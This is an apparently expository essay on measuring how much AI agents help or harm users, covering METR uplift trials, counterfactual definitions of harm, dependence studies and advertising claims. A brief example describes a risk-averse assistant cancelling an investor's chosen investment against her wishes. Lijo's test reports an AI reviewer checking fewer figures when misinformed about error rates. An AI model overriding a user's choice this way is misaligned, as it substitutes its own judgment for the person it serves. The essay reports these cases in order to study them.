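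Uplift on old tasks uses the task list from before AI. Its four documents and four pull requests took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6). Uplift on new tasks uses the list from after AI. Its four documents and eight pull requests take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8). Uplift in value compares the value of each day's work, which METR supposes is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. That value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

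The gain in value falls between the other two because the engineer chose the mix of tasks both times. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of both old tasks in eight hours, but chose a different mix. That mix must be at least as good, so value rose by at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but chose four of each task. The old day's work was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new day's, so value rose by at most 50%.

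The three measures differ more when AI greatly speeds up one task. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. A company could truthfully report any of these, so it should state which list of tasks it used.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ordering by assuming that people divide their time to get the most value and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. People who misjudge this, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did, may move towards tasks that AI does badly. METR acknowledges that the ordering can then reverse.

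### Work people do only because AI makes it cheap

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done without AI. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but the paper argues that it would be a mistake to conclude he had become vastly more productive, because he hadn't thought the apps worth building even after earlier tools reduced the time.

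Ana's choices can put limits on such a gain. Suppose she has her agent compare every hotel in Lisbon before a weekend trip, which takes 15 minutes of her time instead of the ten hours it would take by hand. She never made such comparisons by hand, which suggests that one is worth less than ten hours of her time to her. She now spends 15 minutes on one, so it is presumably worth at least that much. Her gain is therefore between zero and the full difference of 9¾ hours. If she also decided against the comparison when an older agent would have needed an hour of her time, it is worth less than an hour to her, and she gains less than 45 minutes.

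Cunningham and Whitfill do the same calculation with a demand curve, which shows how often someone would do a task, given how long it takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time per task and the new one. Multiplying the time saved per task by the number of tasks people now do can give a far larger figure.

This affects several estimates of AI's benefits. Amy Deng calculated time savings factors for METR's staff from the work they did with AI, so the factors measure uplift on new tasks. METR suspects that people surveyed about speed often think of their new tasks too, which would help explain why its own respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

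Starting from a list of old tasks doesn't always solve the problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They started from standard job descriptions and found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. From chat transcripts, they estimated that Claude cuts the time for these tasks by 80%. One of these tasks is translating written material. A translator may use Claude mainly for the paragraphs where it saves the most time, and may translate more of them because they have become quick. The rest of the translation may be hardly any faster, so METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

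### When a loss is a harm

The size of a loss doesn't decide whether it is a harm. Ana's agent left her $160 worse off than a stronger agent would have, but few people would say that it harmed her. Most people would say it harmed her if it paid a bill late and she was charged a $35 fee.

The most common definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Klocksiem (2012) defends this view against five objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. The two that matter most for AI agents concern losses that would have happened anyway and benefits that someone failed to provide.

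Philosophers call the first of these problems preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. On the simple account, the heart attack therefore did him no harm, which seems wrong.

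Suppose Ana's agent enters the wrong account number, her electricity payment fails, and the utility charges her a $35 late fee. An hour after the failed payment, her bank's systems go down and stay down past the deadline, so a correct payment scheduled for that evening would have failed too. The agent's effect on her spending is therefore zero, and an analyst estimating average savings should record it that way. Ana could still reasonably say that the agent's mistake caused her fee.

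The other problem is that the simple account treats some omissions as harms. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple account Batman harmed him. Likewise, an agent that overlooks a $35 discount leaves Ana as much worse off as one that causes a $35 fee. Klocksiem replies that such comparisons depend on context. Other researchers have tried to build that context into a formal definition that software can use.

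### Comparing an action with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm relative to a default action that the analyst must name. The harm to a person is how much better the default would have turned out for them, or zero if it would not have been better. The benefit is how much worse the default would have turned out, or zero if it would not have been worse. They prove that the average benefit minus the average harm equals the average outcome of the action taken minus the average outcome of the default.

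Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80 out of 100 patients survive, so survival rates alone give no reason to prefer one. But the survivors of the milder treatment include all 50 who would have lived untreated, so it saves 30 people and harms nobody. The riskier treatment saves 40 people and kills 10 who would have lived. Richens and colleagues think doctors would choose the milder one.

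To make software share this preference, they subtract an extra penalty from the expected outcome. The penalty is the expected harm multiplied by a number λ, which sets how much benefit is needed to outweigh each unit of harm. If λ is 0, harms and benefits count equally. If λ is 2, it takes three units of benefit to offset one unit of harm. The doctor described earlier follows this rule, treating only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm.

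They applied this to the drug aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to randomized trial data. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in average effect came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect.

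This is an attractive trade, but a trial can't confirm the 90% figure. Each patient took one dose at a time, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug. The 2% loss in average effect is much easier to test.

In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment. An investor has put in $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

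An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so an investor who would have lost $100 loses $2,000. A cautious assistant might instead subtract a penalty for risk, for example 0.004 times the variance. The clever trade then scores 110 − 40 = 70, but cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels. It gives up an expected $30 to protect the investor from a risk she had chosen to take. An assistant that penalizes harm would not cancel, because the clever trade always leaves her $10 better off than leaving the investment alone and so causes no harm.

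That result depends on the default. If the default is keeping the $80 in cash, the trade harms the investor whenever she gets back less than $80. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question and offer no general method for choosing it. They suggest a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor, and warn that using one default for everything gives odd results.

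### Comparing an outcome with a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real harms. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues could instead make giving no medicine the default, but Beckers and colleagues prefer to specify how well off the person should have been, which they call the default utility.

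On their definition, an action harms a person if her outcome is worse than the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we may hold fixed some of the things that actually happened. In the electricity bill example, the bank's failure did not stop the payment, because the agent's mistake had already stopped it. If we hold that fact fixed and correct the account number, the payment goes through and there is no fee. The agent therefore caused the fee, even though the bank's failure would have led to it anyway.

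The default utility also distinguishes the late fee from the missed discount. If Ana could expect her bills to be paid on time, the fee leaves her below the default. Missing a discount doesn't leave her below it if nobody had led her to expect one. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. An American waiter who relies on tips is harmed when a customer leaves none, but a waiter in a country where people rarely tip is not.

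What they call strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. It steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1, Bob's injury 0.5 and a collision with the stationary car 0.

According to the manufacturer, the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. On that account, hitting the fence harmed Bob, because he ended up with 0.5 instead of 1, but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have given him 0. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle in time, although the manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react. If Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that they disagree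 about which options the car had.

People can also agree on the options but disagree about the default. In another of their examples, an AI system is better than doctors at finding brain tumours overall, but it misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the missed tumour with the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that the family should compare the death only with other results possible under that policy. Ana could have the same argument with her agent's maker if the agent pays 99% of her bills on time, compared with the 95% she used to manage, but misses one she would have remembered.

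Because the default is so flexible, a company could avoid being judged to have harmed anyone by promising very little. It would be fairer to fix the default before the agent acts, for instance by writing down which bills it must pay and how much it may spend.

### Judging by expected outcomes

Some statisticians would avoid these disputes by not asking what would have happened to each person. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* describes one such approach, called interventionist harm, in which an action harms someone if the average outcome for people with the same relevant traits is worse with the action than without it. If an agent raises the share of people like Ana who pay on time from 50% to 60%, giving it to her does not harm her in this sense, even if she would have paid on time without it.

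This fits how medicine often works. When two treatments are equally good on average, doctors may offer either, although some patients would have done better on the other. A company can also check whether it meets this standard by measuring average outcomes. Dawid and Senn go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

Mueller and Pearl objected that averages can miss harm that a counterfactual analysis would find, as in their example of the drug that harmed some men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that in this comparison only the counterfactual analysis uses the data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. An analysis of averages that includes those data also finds the harm, among the men who would avoid the drug.

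They prove in general that, with the same data and the same basic assumptions, one approach establishes that there is some harm exactly when the other does. The two approaches can still lead to different decisions, because people who give extra weight to harm need to know how much of it there is, and the data usually give only a range.

Their result also affects how we interpret the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example. Trials that recorded only survival would show 80% with either treatment and 50% without, which is compatible with neither treatment harming anyone. We need the example's description of how the riskier treatment works to know that it kills people. A doctor might learn this by examining how patients died. An agent's log can provide similar evidence, since it may show that a late fee resulted from a wrong account number rather than an empty bank account.

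### Three versions that beat each other in a circle

Counting the people who are better or worse off can also produce contradictory rankings. Sawant and Stensrud demonstrate this with three options for treating tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, from death to a full cure without side effects. The same numbers work for three versions of an agent, if we score each user's year from 1 (terrible) to 6 (excellent):

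| Version | Lower score | Higher score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (chance 1/6) | 4 (chance 5/6) | 3.5 |
| B | 2 (chance 1/2) | 5 (chance 1/2) | 3.5 |
| C | 3 (chance 5/6) | 6 (chance 1/6) | 3.5 |

These chances limit how many users can do better with one version than another. Between half and two-thirds of users do better with B than with A, and the same range applies to C compared with B. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths do better with A than with C. If a user's scores from the three versions are independent, the figures are 58%, 58% and 69%.

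The circle remains even if we know everything about everyone. Here are six users whose scores match the chances above:

| User | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Replacing A with B helps four of the six users and makes two worse off. The counts are the same for replacing B with C, and for replacing C with A. A company that switches whenever more users gain than lose could therefore cycle through the three forever. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counting harms this way is a poor basis for decisions with more than two options, and that comparing average outcomes avoids the problem.

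### What defenders of the counterfactual view can answer

The circle arises because the count ignores how much each person gains or loses. When B replaces A, four users gain 1 point each and two lose 2 points each, so gains and losses both total 4. The same is true of the other two changes. Richens and colleagues measure the size of harms, and their theorem guarantees that gains and losses are equal here because all three versions have the same average. If harms and benefits count equally, no version is better than another. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the share of people harmed from how much they lose, including when there are more than two options.

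Giving harm extra weight does not make the rankings circular again, as long as the default stays the same. Suppose A is the default. If B replaces it, two users lose 2 points each, and if C replaces it, four users lose 1 point each. The expected harm is the same, so B and C tie, and both rank below A. But if B or C is the default instead, it ranks first. The rankings are consistent, but they favour whichever version people already have. Some would call this reasonable caution, since users have built habits around that version, while others would call it a bias against improvement.

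*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* gives a more general reply. In standard decision theory, a person has preferences between outcomes. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki extend each outcome to include what would have happened under the other decisions. Preferences over these extended outcomes satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out circular preferences. Someone who looks only at what actually happened may still see the person's choices change with the options available. For example, a person who hates causing losses might choose B over A, but choose something else when C is also available, because adding C changes what they could regret about each option.

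This shows that caring about the unchosen outcome can be coherent, but not that people should care about it, and it doesn't provide the information needed to act on it.

Anyone who ranks agents by their average outcome also has to decide how much worse a terrible year is than a poor one. Data can't determine this, and Ana and the company may decide differently. In the example, every version averages 3.5 only because each step on the scale counts the same. Sawant and Stensrud try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are about 4.2 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so B is best and A is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are about 6.7 for A, 5 for B and 5.8 for C, so A is best and B is worst.

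### When a person wants two different things

Ana's own wishes may also conflict. In January, she tells her agent to keep her food deliveries under $100 a month. Late one night in November, after reaching the limit, she tells it to order a $40 meal. Ordering the meal helps her if we go by what she wants that night, but wastes $40 if we go by what she wanted in January.

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage (2026) argues that such conflicts are central to judging agents. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. An agent can follow every instruction and still serve the wrong self, because the instructions come from the present one. In Schrage's example, a finance chief clears seventeen recommendations from agents after midnight because she wants to empty the queue before bed. If she accepts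 sixteen unchanged, she defers to the agents 94% of the time. That rate alone can't show whether she rightly trusts good agents or has stopped paying attention.

Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user writes in advance. Suppose the finance chief's charter tells an agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. Late one night, she orders it to approve one anyway. The agent records the conflict instead of obeying immediately or refusing, and it asks her what has changed, such as an assumption, a constraint or the goal. Schrage gives the charter more authority than the later order because she wrote it when she was thinking carefully and wasn't facing the temptation. He doesn't claim that the earlier self is always right, and he wants people to be able to revise the charter for good reasons.

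Schrage offers no experimental evidence that charters improve decisions. He predicts that people who let agents decide for them will report rising satisfaction and productivity while their judgment weakens. If so, satisfaction surveys would be a poor guide, but the prediction is untested. He also concedes that many people would dislike being questioned so often, and recommends the approach only for important decisions, which might include a late-night share purchase but probably not a late-night meal.

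A company could at least measure how often the two yardsticks disagree. It could record each time Ana overrides one of her own rules and ask her a week later whether she is glad she did. If she regrets eight out of ten late-night purchases, her rule is probably the better guide to whether the agent helped her. If she regrets only one in ten, the rule may be out of date, perhaps because she wrote it before she started working evenings.

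## When users have changed or refuse to go without the agent

An agent can also change the person it works for. After two years with an agent, Ana may have stopped keeping a calendar, forgotten how to file an insurance claim and come to dislike paperwork more. If she then tries a week without it, that week will not resemble the life she would have had if she had never used one.

### Two meanings of "without the agent"

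Suppose Ana now spends 7 hours a week on paperwork with the agent. If she had never had one, she would be spending 9. If she lost it tomorrow, she would spend 13, because she would have to recover her passwords, rebuild her lists and relearn her insurer's website. The cost of losing the agent has two parts:

13 − 7 = (9 − 7) + (13 − 9)

The agent saves her 2 hours a week compared with never having had it. The other 4 hours are there because she now relies on it. If she is deciding whether to cancel, she should start from all 6 hours and allow for that number to fall as she gets back into practice. Only the 2 hours count when judging whether getting the agent was a good idea.

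An agent can therefore be painful to give up even if its user would have been better off never having it. Suppose Ana spends 10 hours a week on paperwork with the agent, because she has to correct its mistakes. She would spend 9 hours if she had never had it, but 13 if she lost it now.

A holdout that starts at launch compares users with people who have never had the agent. An N-of-1 trial that starts after two years of use compares having the agent with going without it now, and a washout of a week or two helps only if Ana's old habits return that quickly. To learn how users would have fared if they had never had the agent, a company must usually start measuring before they get it. Once almost everyone has an agent, the few people who have never used one are likely to be unusual in other ways.

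### METR's second trial with developers

METR ran into this problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial, in which AI had slowed developers down. The new trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones (METR, 2026). They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

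AI saved the returning developers an estimated 18% of their time (from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new ones 4% (from 15% less to 9% more), but both results could be due to chance. METR also considers the figures a poor guide to the true effect, mainly because many developers were unwilling to do some or all of their work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

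This can hide part of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for a total of 23 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that gain most out of the trial, AI saves 8 of the remaining 70 hours, so the trial finds a saving of about 11%, roughly half the true benefit.

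This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, which is uncertain because they misjudged its overall effect in the first trial. But TFD estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. This weakly supports METR's view that its estimates are probably too low.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can bias the results even if people submit every task. Suppose half of all tasks take 4 hours without AI and half take 12, and AI cuts both times by 25%. The averages are 8 hours without AI and 6 with it. If developers abandon half of the long no-AI tasks, the average for the no-AI tasks they finish falls to about 6.7 hours, and AI appears to save only 10%.

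Reliance on AI could bias the comparison in the other direction if the aim is to compare AI with never having had it. The saving is 18% when a task takes 82 minutes with AI and 100 without it, but also when it takes 100 minutes with AI and 122 without it because the developer is out of practice. METR's data give only the ratio between the two conditions, so the returning developers' shift from a slowdown to an apparent speedup could partly reflect slower work by hand, though nothing in the trial indicates that it does.

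### What to time when agents work in the background

Developers who used coding agents often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does another job for 50 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 70 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the agent saved two-thirds of the time when measured by attention, but made the task take 17% longer when measured from start to finish. Several developers told METR they found it hard to report their time in these cases. METR considers this a smaller problem than the missing people and tasks, but it will grow as people run more agents at once.

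Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Task times don't capture these differences. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes having an independent auditor check the finished work for errors without knowing who used AI, and reporting the time saved alongside the extra errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later (18 ÷ 0.03).

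This matters more after months of use, because people who have come to trust an agent may check it less. In Lijo's mathematical model, someone who needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, and who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does, appears to save about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but loses 33.5 minutes once the additional errors are counted. Lijo tested this only on an AI reviewer. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. After a year without obvious trouble, Ana might also underestimate how often her agent errs, and a timed trial would count the time she saved by checking too little as a benefit.

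### Redesigning the experiment

METR listed six ways to continue the research:

| Approach | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people might agree to go without AI | People can put off work until they get AI back |
| The same set task for everyone | Nobody can hold back tasks | The result may not apply to people's own work |
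| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the trial detects only large effects |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | The records have no condition without AI |
| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | People misjudge how they would have done |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human participants are necessary | The tests measure what agents can do, not what a person gains |

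Randomizing developers rather than tasks makes a trial considerably less precise. If developers' average times on comparable tasks vary with a standard deviation of 50%, a trial that splits 57 developers between two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 37% or more. A developer told to work without AI for the whole trial also has more reason to refuse than one who expects to use it for half of the tasks.

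METR has since tried a set task in a November pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Limiting active time instead of time from start to finish also reduces the problem of agents working in the background. But everyone had AI, so the pilot compares only the two models.

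The questionnaires depend on users' memories of working without AI, which get older every year. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. By 2027, many of them may not have worked without AI for years, and they will have to compare their output with what they produced before they changed.

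### When a whole country loses access

A ban avoids the problem of refusal because people can't decline to take part. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) follows software developers for eight weeks before the ban, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. An earlier study it cites compared only the four days before the ban began with the four days after, and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of developers' output, though they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). *AIDev* (2026) cites an estimate that productivity fell by 6.4% during a temporary regional restriction on language models, and that the effect varied by level of experience.

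These studies measure the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. When Italy blocked it, ChatGPT was only a few months old, and most people still remembered how they had worked before. The same ban today would interrupt years of habit and stop agents that do whole tasks, so its effect could be far larger, and more of it could come from users' reliance on the tool.

### Ten minutes with AI, then none

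Randomized experiments can measure how much worse people do after losing AI than if they had never had it. In Ana's case, that is the difference between 13 hours and 9. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 on the first 12, and it already had the solutions, so they could just ask for the answers. It was then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost it got 57% right and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it got 73% right and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as giving up.

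Part of that gap may come from whom they chose to analyse. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. This removed 25% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, because the AI could solve the problems for people who couldn't. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak students.

The second experiment corrected this by giving people a short test before anyone had AI and excluding some based on the results. Among the remaining 585 people, those who lost AI solved 71% of the final problems and those who had never had it solved 77%. The effect fell from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.19. Those who lost AI skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions, and the gaps were larger. People who had lost AI answered 76% correctly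 and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

A short-term drop in performance appeared in all three experiments, so the evidence for it is fairly strong. The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. Neither result shows that anyone lost a skill. People with AI had less practice on the first problems, and they had just lost a tool without warning, so they may have been annoyed or needed a few minutes to adjust. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers. A 15-minute experiment can't show whether the gap would close after ten more problems or grow after a year of use.

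How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

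### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half were allowed to use AI, and about two-thirds of them did, nearly always GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.

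About a week later, 204 of the students returned for another test and essay, and none of them could use AI. The group that had been allowed AI still scored 5.1 points higher, and their essays were clearer and more relevant. Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that it explains at most about a third.

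The students had more reason to learn than the people working on fractions, since correct answers earned them lottery tickets for $100 prizes. They also used AI differently. Almost half of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while about a third had it do the work for them. Students who had AI do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who had asked for explanations kept much of their gain on the tests. These comparisons again depend on how students chose to use AI, and the estimates are imprecise.

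Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect of AI on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. High-school students who practised with plain GPT-4, for example, did 0.19 standard deviations worse on a later exam without it.

AI therefore doesn't always leave people less able to work alone. The risk is greatest when it does the work for them, which is what people want from a personal agent. Ana, for example, got hers to avoid reading about insurance. But losing a skill harms her only if she needs it again, for example because the agent fails, its price rises, or she has to notice that it has chosen a bad policy. In both studies, people either spent about as long on the task with AI as without it or worked through a fixed set of problems. Someone who uses AI to finish sooner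 and then does something else may learn less than these students did.

### Four days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked people in South Korea who used language models heavily at work or university to give them up for four working days. Ten completed the study, writing at least five diary entries a day and giving interviews afterwards.

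Several participants abandoned tasks or postponed them until the study was over. One participant stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Measuring their working hours over the four days would have missed the postponed work and the lower standards, so it would have understated how much going without affected them.

They also often underestimated how long a task would take without a language model. The developers in METR's first trial made the opposite error, believing AI had saved them time when it had not. People who now rarely work without AI may misjudge their unaided speed in either direction, so a company can't correct their answers by assuming that everyone exaggerates the benefit.

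All ten participants said that language models had hindered their skills, and one student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week. But they also said that without the models they understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own. Oh and colleagues conclude that people had reorganized their work around a tool they expected to be there, and caution against treating the disruption as a loss of skill. That interpretation is reasonable, but the study had no comparison group and its ten participants were chosen because they relied heavily on language models, so it can't show how common either explanation is.

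### Does refusing show benefit or dependence?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the developers who refused to work without AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the refusals as a sign that AI has real value, which depends on how much of a task is new. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, argues that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. METR thinks the main reason is that developers expect more from AI than they used to, and that the lower pay also contributed.

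Both explanations can be true of the same person. Ana would refuse to give up her agent because she would lose 6 hours a week without it. Only 2 of those hours are a benefit compared with never having had the agent, but her refusal doesn't show that. The amount she would pay to keep it has the same problem. A company could raise its price to the value of all 6 hours before she would leave, and then cite her payments as proof of how much the agent helps her.

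People may also refuse because working without the agent has become unpleasant. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In the Middlebury experiment, students who could use AI rated their enjoyment of the learning task 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale. Greater enjoyment is a benefit even if the work doesn't get done faster.

An experiment with three groups could separate benefit from dependence. A company would randomly give some new customers the agent and withhold it from others. After six months, it would take the agent away from a random half of those who had it, and then measure how all three groups did on the same tasks for several months:

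- If people who lost the agent do as well as those who never had it, they have not become dependent in any way that affects their work, and their reluctance to give it up reflects its benefits.
- If they do worse at first but catch up within weeks, they had lost habits and arrangements that they could rebuild.
- If they are still behind after several months, they have probably lost a skill or an opportunity to learn one.

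Liu and colleagues ran a version of this that lasted 15 minutes. None of these studies covers months of use. A months-long experiment would have to allow for people who refuse to give up the agent, so the company should ask for consent before anyone gets the agent and keep measuring those who drop out.

For people who already rely on AI, the best substitute is an old record of their own work. METR has times from early 2025 for tasks that the ten returning developers did without AI. It could ask independent engineers to find equally difficult tasks from the later trial, then check whether the same developers now take longer without AI. With ten developers, the comparison could detect only a large change, and it would still omit the tasks they held back from the trial.

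### What the verdict of a changed user is worth

Even if Ana knew exactly how many hours the agent saved her, she might judge it differently after two years because her preferences have changed. Suppose that throughout that time, compared with never having had it, the agent saves her 2 hours a week and costs her $30 a week in fees and mistakes. When she signed up, she would have paid $10 to avoid an hour of paperwork, so by that standard the agent left her $10 a week worse off. Now she would pay $25, so by her new standard it leaves her $20 a week better off.

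Her new standard may be the better one. Perhaps she never knew how much she disliked paperwork until she had a year without it. The Middlebury students offer some evidence that experience can improve people's judgment. Those who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.8, much closer to the measured effect of 5.1. But they had used AI in the experiment for only half an hour, which left little time for a habit to form.

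Her new standard could also be a side effect of using the agent regularly. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to expect every task to be quick, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, working without the agent seems worse the longer someone uses it, and satisfaction can rise while the service stays the same.

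A company with a holdout can measure such a shift by showing users and non-users the same description of an ordinary week of paperwork and asking how much they would pay to avoid it. If users offer $25 an hour and the holdout offers $10, using the agent has changed what people want, and the company should report the agent's value by both standards. Ana could try something similar alone. Before she starts, she could write down what would make the agent worth keeping, then answer the same question again after a month without it. If her figure falls back to $10, the higher one was probably a habit. If it stays at $25, she may have learned something about herself, or a month may have been too short for the habit to fade.

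## What can be claimed to a user, a regulator or a court

How certain someone needs to be about the agent's effect on Ana depends on what they will do with the answer. If she thinks it is 60% likely to be saving her time, she can reasonably keep it, since she can cancel next month. A company that wants to advertise the saving needs evidence before it publishes the claim. If Ana sues over a ruinous loss, an American civil court will ask whether the agent more likely than not caused it.

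### Four claims about a benefit

A company can make at least four claims about its agent, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What often passes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain on average | A randomized comparison with a stated baseline, counting everyone assigned | A satisfaction survey, or a test of the new version against the old one |
| Users like you gain | The same comparison among people with the same recorded traits, confirmed on new data | The average for all users, or one similar customer's story |
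| You have gained so far on this measure | Periods with and without the agent in random order, with a margin of error | "Your agent saved you 12 hours" |
| This action left you better off | A record of the alternative, and good reason to think the user would have taken it | A discount from the list price |

A figure like 12 hours can come from multiplication. Suppose the agent answered 144 emails last month, and the company assumes each would have taken Ana 5 minutes. That makes 12 hours, but the only fact about Ana in the calculation is the number of emails. If she would have ignored half of them, and she spent 3 hours checking the agent's replies, the agent saved her 3 hours. The company could truthfully tell her that the agent answered 144 emails. If a randomized trial had found that users like her saved about 3 hours a month, the company could tell her that too.

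An accurate message to her after her own twenty-week trial would be that her paperwork took about 1.5 hours less in weeks with the agent, but that this could be due to chance. That is less appealing than "12 hours", and it covers only time, not whether she also spent more money.

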